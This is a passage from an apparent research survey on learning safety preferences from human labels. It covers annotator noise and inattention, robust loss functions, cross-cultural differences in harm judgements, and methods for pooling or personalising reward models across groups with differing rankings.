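Experiments with simulated preferences support the case for correct constraints. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* deals with design problems, such as choosing the dimensions of a car, where every design has between two and nine measured qualities. A program alternates between evaluating a new design and asking a decision maker which of two evaluated designs is better. It starts with 10 or 20 comparisons and adds one per round. A run's score is its regret, the gap between the best design found and the best possible one.

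The paper's method, MoNNE, learns the decision maker's preferences with eight small monotone networks, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. On six problems, the paper compared MoNNE with random search, two methods that ignore preferences until the end, a method that learns preferences over the design variables, a weighted sum with positive weights, an unconstrained Gaussian process, and a single monotone network that estimated uncertainty differently. MoNNE had the lowest regret of the preference-learning methods on five of the six problems. The weighted sum did slightly better on the other, where the true preference was itself a weighted sum.

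To simulate mistakes, the paper added random noise to the difference between the two designs' true values, so errors were more common when those values were close. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the main experiments. With that much noise, the monotone networks predicted 86% to 96% of new comparisons correctly, depending on the problem, and the Gaussian process predicted 82% to 92%.

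Further tests used noise levels of 0 and 0.5, and MoNNE beat the Gaussian process at every level. The most striking case was a vehicle-safety problem whose values span only about 0.6. With noise of 0.5, a decision maker comparing two designs whose values differ by a third of that range gives the right answer about 66% of the time. The Gaussian process deteriorated badly on this problem, while MoNNE still worked reasonably well.

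The paper credits this robustness to the constraint, but the test can't separate the constraint's effect from the other differences between the two methods. An unconstrained version of the network ensemble also beat the Gaussian process, and the paper didn't test that version at the different noise levels. MoNNE used its own rule for choosing questions, which worked better than the Gaussian process's rule when answers were noisy. The clearest evidence that the constraint helps is therefore that the ensemble had lower regret with it than without it across the problems tested.

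A formula, rather than people, generated every answer. The simulated preferences also followed the constraint, so the experiments show the benefit of a correct constraint but don't test the harm of a wrong one. The networks received exact measurements of each quality, whereas a safety team has to estimate from text whether a letter contains a threat.

### Inattention

Random flips weaken every preference by the same factor. Inattention can hide one difference while leaving another in plain sight, and this is much harder to correct. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents it with a small change to the Bradley–Terry model. If Δ is the score gap that an annotator would perceive after careful reading, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b is

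η + βΔ.

The factor β measures how much attention the difference receives and is zero when nobody notices it. The term η covers influences unrelated to the true gap, such as a habit of choosing the longer letter.

The labels determine the sum but not its parts. With a true gap of 2.2 and an attention factor of 0.1, a veiled threat leads raters to prefer the safer letter 55% of the time. A trivial difference in tone, with a gap of 0.22 and full attention, gives the same result. A Bradley–Terry model would give both differences the same small weight. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because they are close from pairs that are hard to judge because the difference is hidden, and argues that subtle misbehaviour by AI systems belongs to the second group.

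Less attentive annotators need to provide more labels, even if they have no other bias. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to find the better item grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), where β measures attention and Δ is the gap between the items. For a gap of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, this means at least four labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1.

When raters have a bias unrelated to safety, more labels can make the model more certain of the wrong order. Suppose the veiled threat comes in a polished letter, and polish shifts the log-odds by 0.8 in that letter's favour. With β = 0.2 and a true gap of 2.2, the safer letter's log-odds are 0.2 × 2.2 − 0.8 = −0.36, so raters choose it only 41% of the time.

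The order can also go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, recast here as letters. Letter A is the safest and C is the least safe, but A is long and annotators only skim it, so they choose it over each of the others just 60% of the time. B and C are short, and annotators choose B over C 88% of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows these overall win rates, so it places B above A.

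To look for such effects in real votes, Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models in Chatbot Arena. Cyclic patterns, which no single score can reproduce, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny in practice. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce it even if every voter paid attention. The excess was no longer significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

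A second analysis suggests that response times could help when comparisons are noisy. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the same difference in angle on their choices varied sixfold from person to person. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the gap that a single label almost entirely lacked. Annotation platforms could easily record these times, but it is uncertain whether the pattern carries over to letters, where a slow answer may just mean that the letter was long.

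Known order is especially useful here because it can supply information missing from the labels. If a program reliably detects threats that annotators skim past, a hard constraint keeps threat-free letters ranked above threatening ones, however the annotators voted. But the constraint doesn't help with veiled threats that both the program and the annotators miss.

### Answers made up on the spot

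Some annotators may have no settled judgement to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the wording brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100.

Annotators rated three pairs of prompts that were essentially the same request in different words. On these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In another dataset, PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on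 three occasions.

These are ratings, so they don't directly measure the noise in pairwise comparisons. Four other pairs in PluriHarms give a closer measure, because one prompt in each was clearly more harmful than the other. Annotators rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. So serious reversals seem less common than large swings in the ratings, which fits the earlier evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate.

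Ghafouri and colleagues also conclude that the errors skewed in one direction rather than cancelling out. Annotators with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this pattern, because an annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point inconsistency and so counts as both consistent and strict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Screening out unreliable people in advance would also be difficult, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

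*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides contrasting evidence. It trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels and found that performance stayed stable under a systematic shift of the labels but degraded under random noise. The results probably differ because the systematic errors differ. A shift that affects all replies equally leaves most of their order intact, whereas missing veiled threats changes the order of exactly the replies that matter. Accuracy on the safety part of one benchmark remained between 74% and 90% unless every label was random. The benchmark's safety pairs may be easy, and the result provides little evidence about borderline ones.

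### Robust losses and repeated labels

If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct the loss for it. Let L(w, l) be the usual loss for a label in which w beat l, and L(l, w) the loss if the label had gone the other way. The corrected loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for direct preference optimisation, is

[(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. According to the guide, flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation. But the averaging helps only when there are many labels per pair or strong sharing between pairs. On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss has no lower limit. With e = 0.2, it is −0.54 at a score gap of 2 and −1.3 at a gap of 4, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap. Softened labels use a plus sign where the corrected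 loss has a minus, which keeps the gap finite. With few labels, overconfidence is often a greater danger than bias, so softening may be safer even though it doesn't remove the bias.

Garg and Manwani (2019), in *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression under Label Noise*, made a similar correction for severity levels. They assumed that annotators confuse neighbouring levels more often than distant ones. Their corrected loss keeps the thresholds between levels in order, but only on average over the noise, and it is harder to minimise because it is no longer convex (bowl-shaped).

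Symmetric losses don't require knowing the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the opposite label add up to a constant. One example is σ(−g), where g is the score gap in favour of the recorded winner. If labels are flipped at rate e, the average loss is (1 − 2e) times the clean loss plus a constant, so the same scores minimise both. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for every flip rate below one half. However, σ(−g) recovers the order but not the probabilities. It is also nearly flat when a pair is badly misordered, so training corrects large mistakes slowly.

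*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from the replies' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how confidently the model already separates them. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* requires that a flipped label lose its influence as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. Both approaches limit the damage from careless labels. But because a correct but surprising label looks just like a mistake, they can also discount the label of the one annotator who spotted a veiled threat that the model and the other annotators missed.

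Developers should be cautious about claims of robustness. Researchers often test these methods by randomly reversing a fixed share of labels, a set-up that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls standard, but more labels would average out that kind of noise anyway.

Asking several people the same question is simpler, but it uses up the labeling budget. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. By the formula for random flips, 300 single labels on different pairs are equivalent to about 108 error-free labels, while majority verdicts on 100 pairs are equivalent to about 63. Labeling new pairs is therefore usually better for training a model that shares information between replies. Repeated labels are more useful for estimating the noise rate, building a reliable test set and finding borderline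 cases.

Having more annotators judge the same pair doesn't correct for inattention. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of wrongly choosing a letter with a veiled threat, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time and a majority of 11 chooses it 75% of the time. It would be better to spend the same money on fewer annotators who read the letters carefully.

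## How do safety judgements differ across cultures, and which orderings survive?

Careful annotators in two countries can compare the same two letters and reach opposite verdicts. If they disagree because their standards differ, rather than because of label noise, more labels will only let us measure the disagreement more precisely. Whether their disagreement undermines a built-in ordering depends on what they disagree about.

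### Three ways to disagree about a letter

Groups can draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, weigh attributes differently, or disagree about whether an attribute is good at all.

Suppose two groups score the letters with the same weights as before (2.2 for no threat, 1.1 for a lawful alternative and 0.2 for soft wording) but draw the line for acceptable letters in different places. One group accepts any letter that scores at least 2, so it accepts the four without a threat. The other requires at least 3, so it also insists on a lawful alternative. The groups label two of the eight letters differently, 101 and 100, but they rank all 28 pairs the same way. Comparisons therefore don't reveal where each group draws the line, and the difference breaks no ordering constraint.

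A moved line does matter for the cost models described earlier, which pool safe/unsafe verdicts and therefore need everyone to apply the same standard.

Suppose one group cares more about wording than about the lawful alternative, so those two weights swap. Two pairs change order: 010 against 001, and 110 against 101. The dominance pairs keep their order whatever the weights, because one letter in each is at least as good on every attribute. Different trade-offs can therefore affect only the other nine pairs. If both groups score letters by a weighted sum, they can disagree on at most eight of them.

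A disagreement about direction is more serious. Suppose one group considers blunt wording safer because soft wording can disguise a threat. This group reverses the four of the 19 dominance pairs that differ only in wording, such as 111 over 110. In five others, such as 101 over 000, the letter originally ranked safer has soft wording and at least one other advantage. These pairs become open because the group has to weigh the wording against the other advantages. In the remaining ten, both letters have the same wording, so the order doesn't change.

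| Disagreement | The 19 dominance pairs | The 9 open pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the line between safe and unsafe lies | No change | No change |
| How much each attribute counts | No change | The groups may rank them differently |
| Whether soft wording is good | 4 reversed, 5 become open, 10 stand | 5 become settled for the group that prefers blunt wording, 4 stay open |

An open pair can keep the same order in both groups. If the second group gives soft wording a weight of −0.2 and keeps the other weights, it still prefers 101 to 000, and the two groups disagree on only four of the 28 pairs. A developer who leaves the weight on soft wording unconstrained keeps exactly the ten dominance pairs on which both groups must agree.

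*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in several countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI and to rate each proposal on a seven-point scale. Chinese respondents rated all proposals higher, which probably reflects how they use rating scales. The pairwise choices remove this difference. Both methods ranked the countries similarly by how strongly respondents favoured safety-oriented proposals over innovation-oriented ones.

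### What labels on single items show

Most evidence on group differences comes from people who labelled one item at a time, so it is hard to tell whether groups rank items differently or only draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

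The groups are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The reason for it is less clear. Some White raters may have missed the allusion to racist murders, and others may have noticed it but had a higher threshold for "unsafe". Both groups might still have preferred a reply that recognised the allusion, but nobody asked them to compare replies.

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), raters in the United States and India labelled 990 individual conversations, with 40 raters for each. The votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly even on about a quarter of the conversations, a split that the usual three to five labels could easily miss. American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, but culture doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Of the 19 raters who took part again four months later, 11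 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times.

For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity instead of country. The raters scored about 1,000 computer-generated images one at a time, from 0 for completely safe to 4 for completely unsafe. Women's scores averaged 1.08 and men's 0.85, while Black raters' scores averaged 1.20 and White raters' 0.77. These differences are statistically significant but modest. A randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

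The 630 people and trained safety experts seem to weigh kinds of harm differently. The 630 often saw harm in images that the experts considered safe, especially images involving bias and stereotypes, but they gave a score of zero to many violent images that the experts had flagged. A moved line could produce all of the averages above, but it fits this pattern less well, because someone who only has a stricter line would be stricter about both bias and violence. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the later DIVE dataset, also reports that Black raters agreed more with the policy-based assessments of bias.

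### Telling a moved line from a different ranking

Single-item labels can sometimes show that two groups differ in more than strictness. If the groups ranked items identically and differed only in strictness, the stricter group would reject everything the lenient group rejects. So if each group rejects some items that the other accepts, they must rank the items differently.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed existing safety ratings by people from different countries. They sorted the countries into four quadrants on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarises answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in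 exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe.

About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

The clearest comparison uses the 990 conversations rated in the United States and India, because these raters fall into only two quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues found 107 conversations that only the Indian quadrant considered unsafe and 23 that only the American one did. If Indian raters were simply stricter, that would explain the 107 but not the 23. Either the two groups rank some conversations differently or some of the 23 are due to chance. Chance probably explains some of them, because across the datasets the share of items classed as culturally sensitive fell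 from about 10% to 3% when the probability required for that label rose from 50% to 70%.

A person's country is also a weak predictor of their judgement. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values) improved predictions beyond age, gender and ethnicity. But it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average, so most of the differences between people lie within cultural zones.

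### Do severity levels keep their order abroad?

Severity rankings of harms are the closest thing to ordering constraints that researchers have compared across many countries. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 types of content, from clickbait to child exploitation imagery. Each participant judged a random half of the types, one at a time, stating how large a fine the person who posted it deserved and how much Facebook should spend on removing it immediately. The average answers gave a ranking for each country.

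No two countries produced the same severity ranking. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. If these are Spearman correlations, the usual kind for rankings, two countries put roughly 72% to 86% of pairs in the same order. A developer who applied one country's full ranking in another would then contradict local opinion on roughly 14% to 28% of pairs.

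The countries' rankings were most similar for the mildest and most severe harms. Clickbait came last or second to last in every country. Among harms of middling severity, the sale of marijuana ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia but low in Brazil and the United States. The largest gaps were for the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury, which each ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. For 18 of the 66 types of harm, the gap was at least 33 places, or half the list.

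These figures probably overstate the disagreement in the middle. An item at the top or bottom of a list can move in only one direction, and each type received only about 100 ratings per country, so chance also shifts the ranks. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, individual raters showed a similar pattern, disagreeing most about single prompts with intermediate to high levels of harm.

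Safe/unsafe labels can hide such disagreements, because people in different countries can agree that nearly everything on a list is harmful and still disagree widely about what is worse. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the survey by Jiang and colleagues and found that every type of content counted as unsafe under their usual threshold. Even with a higher threshold, only two of the 66 types counted as unsafe in just one quadrant.

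For severity constraints, the evidence supports ranking the most severe harms above the mildest ones and leaving the middle to local comparisons. This resembles the earlier advice to constrain only pairs at least two levels apart, but that advice was meant to guard against mistakes by the classifiers that assigned the levels. More accurate levels would fix those mistakes, but they wouldn't settle whether selling marijuana is worse than spreading false news.

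Some orderings seem to hold across countries even when the gaps between ratings differ. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), people in China, Europe and the United States rated conventional traffic surveillance, an AI-powered version and a version that publicly shames offenders. All three regions rated public shaming the riskiest and least acceptable, but the differences between the three types were smaller in China. A constraint that ranks public shaming as the riskiest would fit all three regions, while a cutoff tuned to American scores might not work in China.

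Homan and colleagues found something similar within a pool of American and Indian raters. More serious harm in a conversation affected the judgements of every ethnic group, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result for that group needs replication.

### When people compare pairs

Comparisons are better evidence about rankings because they don't depend on where people draw the line between safe and unsafe. In the closest cross-country study of safety comparisons, *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. Participants compared pairs of street photographs on ten qualities, including which street looked safer, livelier or more suitable for cycling. A companion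 paper, *It is not always greener on the other side* (2025), reports that each person made 50 comparisons, for a total of 50,000, using 400 photographs.

The median safety score hardly varied between countries, largely because of the scoring method. Each win for one street is a loss for another, so the scores tend to balance out within a country, whichever streets win. Two countries could rank the photographs in opposite orders and still have the same median, so similar medians don't show that people agree.

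Within countries, demographic groups differed on safety more often than on any of the other nine qualities. In the American sample, for instance, safety scores differed by income and education. But Quintana and colleagues found only eight significant differences across all ten qualities, and they didn't test an ordering constraint, such as whether better lighting makes a street look safer to every group. A developer could test such a constraint on the study's data, though participants judged how safe a place looked rather than whether an AI output was harmful.

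The main early source for chatbot replies was PRISM, a 2024 dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people born or living in many countries. Participants chose the reply they preferred, not specifically the safer one. They also wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator. Because a person in Mexico and a person in Britain compared different replies, the data can't show whether they would have disagreed about the same pair.

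### Similar replies hide disagreement

Even a diverse group of annotators can reveal a disagreement only if the replies differ in the relevant way. Suppose a language model writes only softly worded letters. The four profiles are then 111, 101, 011 and 001, which form six pairs. A group that prefers soft wording and a group that prefers blunt wording would agree on all six pairs if they weighed the other two attributes alike. A developer might conclude that the groups share a ranking, although they would disagree once a blunt letter appeared.

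Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real chatbots in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose one of four replies. Researchers had prepared three of the replies, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. Participants were therefore choosing between values in ordinary replies, not judging safety.

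Within every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular replies, and in whether they preferred replies stressing security or self-expression. Neither rewarding nor penalising an attribute like "affirms the user's faith" would therefore suit everyone in one country, let alone in all five. The real differences may be smaller than those in the survey, because each person's position on each scale rests on only about seven choices, and chance alone would separate people somewhat.

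The same researchers tested 21 language models, which varied much less. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model to write four replies together that represented diverse values.

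They also tested whether more varied replies make different preferences easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they had a language model label replies according to one set of values at a time, then tried four ways of adapting another language model to those labels. With ordinary replies, the adapted models expressed the target values barely more often than the originals, even when 21 different models had written the replies. With deliberately varied replies from one model, fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same language model chose the labels and judged the results, so these percentages may be too high, but the comparison between the two kinds of replies is fair.

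The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons (the first version had almost 200,000). The annotators were a separate group of 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset, unlike PRISM, can show people disagreeing about the same replies. But it records general preferences, and the reply people prefer isn't necessarily the one they consider safer.

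Before imposing an ordering constraint on several countries, a developer should check that the test pairs vary in the attribute being ordered. For example, agreement among annotators is weak evidence that soft wording is good if they have seen almost no blunt letters.

### How reward models do on cultural tests

Existing reward models are moderately good at recognising culturally suitable replies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), introduced CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 sets of replies for ten cultures, each represented by one language. A reward model must pick the one suitable reply out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model acting as a judge, scored highest at 76.5%. The best reward model that outputs a single score reached 73.0%. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% in German but 69.9%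 in Arabic.

The leading models did consistently well on safety and worst on values. The safety questions came from collections of toxic text in several languages, and the benchmark assumes one right answer per culture. A high safety score therefore shows that a model can recognise toxic replies in Korean or Spanish, but not that Korean and Spanish speakers rank borderline replies alike, or that the model can detect when their rankings differ.

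Language models wrote both the suitable and the unsuitable replies, and people checked a sample of 200 sets for each culture. In further tests, most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on the cultural content. A letter that names a local custom might therefore score well even if its advice is unsuitable. CARB scores were still useful for choosing a reward model. Across 17 reward models, the scores explained over 60% of the variation in how well language models trained with those reward models did on cultural tasks, while scores on a translated general benchmark explained under 10%.

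Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models can stand in for annotators from other countries by having four models predict the verdicts of the cultural quadrants. On the dataset that covered all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently beat the rule of always answering "unsafe". This result is a reason for caution about *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which used language models to play people from six regions. Each simulated region scored harms specific to its own culture 0.6 to 1.35 points out of 10 higher than the other regions did. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from simulated annotators and may not hold for people.

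### A phone number that only works in one country

Annotators can also bring local assumptions into labels even when their values don't conflict. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. If 80% of labels favour a reply with the number over an otherwise identical one without it, a Bradley–Terry model scores the first reply ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. Unless the model has information about the user's location, it adds the same amount for a user in Nairobi.

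The attribute "gives the American hotline number" is good in one country and useless in another. But people everywhere would presumably agree that a working number is better than one that doesn't work, so the developer can replace the attribute with "gives a number that works where the user lives". The ordering then has a good chance of holding everywhere, although the facts needed to apply it differ from place to place.

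The lawful alternative in the neighbour's letter needs the same treatment. Free mediation may be available in one city but not in another, and a complaint to the landlord is useless if the neighbour owns the house. A program that only looks for the word "mediation" would count the letter as offering a lawful alternative in both cities. Defining attributes by whether they help the actual user makes the order more reliable but harder to apply, because the developer needs local knowledge and may not know where the user is.

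Better definitions won't resolve every disagreement, because two groups can agree about how soft a letter is and what effect it will have, and still disagree about whether the softness makes it safer.

### Has anyone tested the orderings themselves?

No published study appears to have used people's pairwise comparisons of safety to test ordering constraints across cultures. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records for safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their geographic or cultural background. Only eight qualified, and their safety data consist of ratings or labels for single items. The larger comparison datasets record which replies people prefer, but not which they consider safer.

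People everywhere would plausibly rank a letter without a threat above the same letter with one, but this is untested. Some evidence, such as the agreement across cultures about the most severe harms, points that way, but none of it comes from people comparing replies that differ in only one attribute.

Researchers could test this directly by showing annotators in each country the same pairs of letters and asking which letter is safer. The two letters in each pair would differ only in a threat, a lawful alternative or soft wording. About 30 answers per country would be enough for clear attributes, as in the earlier check on dominance pairs, but small effects would take many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one country prefers soft wording 55% of the time and another only 45%, researchers would need about 390 independent answers from each. Collecting these across many different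 letters would also show whether the preference depends on what the letter is about.

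## How can one model be trained on groups that rank differently?

Suppose a user asks for the frightening letter and a chatbot has three possible replies. Reply x only refuses, y refuses and suggests mediation, and z is a stern but lawful letter. One group, 60% of the annotators, wants the chatbot to stay out of the dispute and ranks the replies x, y, z from best to worst. The other 40% think a bare refusal helps nobody and rank them y, z, x. Reply x wins a majority vote against each of the others, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's labels ranks y first.

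### What a pooled model learns

When labels are unlimited and cover all pairs equally, the model ranks items by Borda count, which is an item's average chance of winning a comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in 2024 for people whose preferences differ in ways the data doesn't record. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) builds on their theorem.

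| Reply | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The fitted model scores y 0.31 above x, and x 1.24 above z. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer y to x, but only 40% do. The majority votes here don't form a cycle, unlike those in the earlier example of pooled preferences.

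Ranking y first may be a good compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% rank x last, but the developer never decided to favour compromises. If z were not in the dataset, x would beat y by 60% to 40%.

The order also depends on how many labels each group gives. If the first group supplied 70% of them, x would total 1.4 and y 1.3, and the model would reproduce that group's ranking exactly. This happens once the group's share passes two-thirds. Lin and Brown prove more generally that the share needed to guarantee that the model reproduces a group's ranking depends on how far apart the rankings are. For n replies, it lies between one half and (n − 1)/n. A group that disagrees with the others only about neighbouring replies needs a bare majority of the labels, which it may have only because the developer recruited more annotators from that group.

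### When a shared safety judgement survives

If every group prefers reply a to reply b, and the labels cover all pairs equally, the pooled model also ranks a above b. Anyone who ranks b above some third reply also ranks a above it, so a wins at least as often as b against every other reply, and a also wins against b. The pooled model therefore preserves the order of any dominance pair that every group ranks the same way.

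Lin and Brown use this to show when a shared concern for safety survives pooling. They assume that each person's score is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, and that the shared part subtracts a penalty K for each unsafe action. If the personal part lies between −m and m for each of L actions, it can favour an unsafe sequence over a safe one by at most 2Lm. When K is larger than 2Lm, everyone ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one, and so does the pooled model.

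The letters can meet a similar condition. With the earlier weights of 2.2, 1.1 and 0.2, the last two attributes add at most 1.3, so all four threat-free letters outrank all four threatening ones. The same holds for a group that swaps the two smaller weights, so pooling preserves the order of all 16 pairs that match a threat-free letter with a threatening one. But if another group gave "no threat" a weight of only 1, it would rank 011, a softly worded threat that offers mediation, above 100. The groups would then disagree about that pair, and pooling might not preserve its order.

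Groups that agree about what is harmful may still tolerate different amounts of it. If one group accepts at most one insult in a letter and another accepts up to three, they agree only that more than three is too many. Lin and Brown point out that, in general, the loosest limit is the only one that all groups share.

Their experiments covered six simulated control tasks. The simulated people had different goals, such as moving quickly or slowly, but shared a safety rule. Formulas generated all the preferences. In two of the tasks, the researchers examined a reward model trained on data in which the group with one goal supplied ten times as many labels as each of the other groups. The model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overrated behaviour that suited the majority's goal.

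That bias matters when a developer reuses the learned reward to make an agent safe in a new task. Lin and Brown added the learned reward to the new task's reward, and the results depended heavily on how the two were weighted. On average across the weights they tried, the agents committed 35% as many safety violations as an agent that ignored safety, and 45% as many when the labels were unbalanced.

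Their own method infers each simulated person's goal from a set of 16 answers by that person. It learns a skill for each inferred goal, then restricts the new agent to combining those skills. Violations stayed between 2% and 4% whether or not the labels were balanced, and the agents earned over 90% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule.

These results are limited evidence about scarce labels, because the balanced datasets contained 80,000 comparisons for each goal. Cutting the number of answer sets or adding random flips made the agents less safe but had little effect on how well they did the task. In a small language test with two simulated users, the method avoided every harmful reply but followed the new task's preferences 75% of the time, compared with 95% for a method that ignored safety. Lin and Brown say it is an open question whether real people's labels contain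 the shared structure their method assumes.

### Mixing a few typical preferences

A developer can keep differences between people without training a model for each person. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe everyone as a mixture of a few prototypes, or typical preferences. Training has three parts:

1. A shared network learns how similar replies are, using everyone's labels.
2. The same labels determine a small number of prototypes.
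3. Each person's own labels determine how much weight that person gives each prototype. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

For a new person, the network and prototypes stay fixed, so only the mixing weights have to be learned from that person's labels. Suppose one prototype gives a lawful alternative a weight of 1.1 and soft wording 0.2, and the other swaps those numbers. Someone who is three-quarters the first prototype and one-quarter the second gives a lawful alternative 0.875 and soft wording 0.425. Both prototypes give soft wording a positive weight, so no mixture of them can give it a negative one. The model therefore can't represent someone who considers soft wording harmful, and more labels from that person alone won't help.

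Chen and colleagues tested the method with two prototypes on summaries of Reddit posts. After ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted 91.6% of their other choices. Ordinary direct preference optimisation predicted 55.4%, and a personalised version predicted about 55%. With 20 comparisons, the method was as accurate for new people as for people in the training data.

However, this test was easy because the preferences were artificial. One group always favoured longer summaries and the other shorter ones, so a single answer could in principle reveal someone's group. People who differ in several ways would probably need to answer more questions. On real choices between computer-generated images, the improvement over the best earlier model was only 2.5%, and neither test concerned safety.

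### Matching the split of votes

A developer can reproduce how people split even if nobody recorded who gave each label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a weighted set of reward models that vote on each pair. The set is pairwise calibrated if the share of votes for each reply equals the share of people who prefer it. For the three replies above, two reward models with weights of 60% and 40% would match every split exactly.

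The set of reward models can be small. Drawing k annotators at random and copying their preferences gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models are enough for a typical error of ten percentage points. This only shows that a good set exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable. In practice, they therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

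A calibrated set of reward models can't be used to identify the real groups, because different groups can produce the same splits. If every pair splits evenly, half the people may rank x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, or half may rank y, x, z and the other half z, x, y. The method therefore doesn't require knowing which group each annotator belongs to, but a developer who wants to measure the splits needs several people to judge the same pair. With five annotators on an evenly split pair, chance adds 0.05 to the measured squared error, five times the 0.01 that 25 reward models can achieve.

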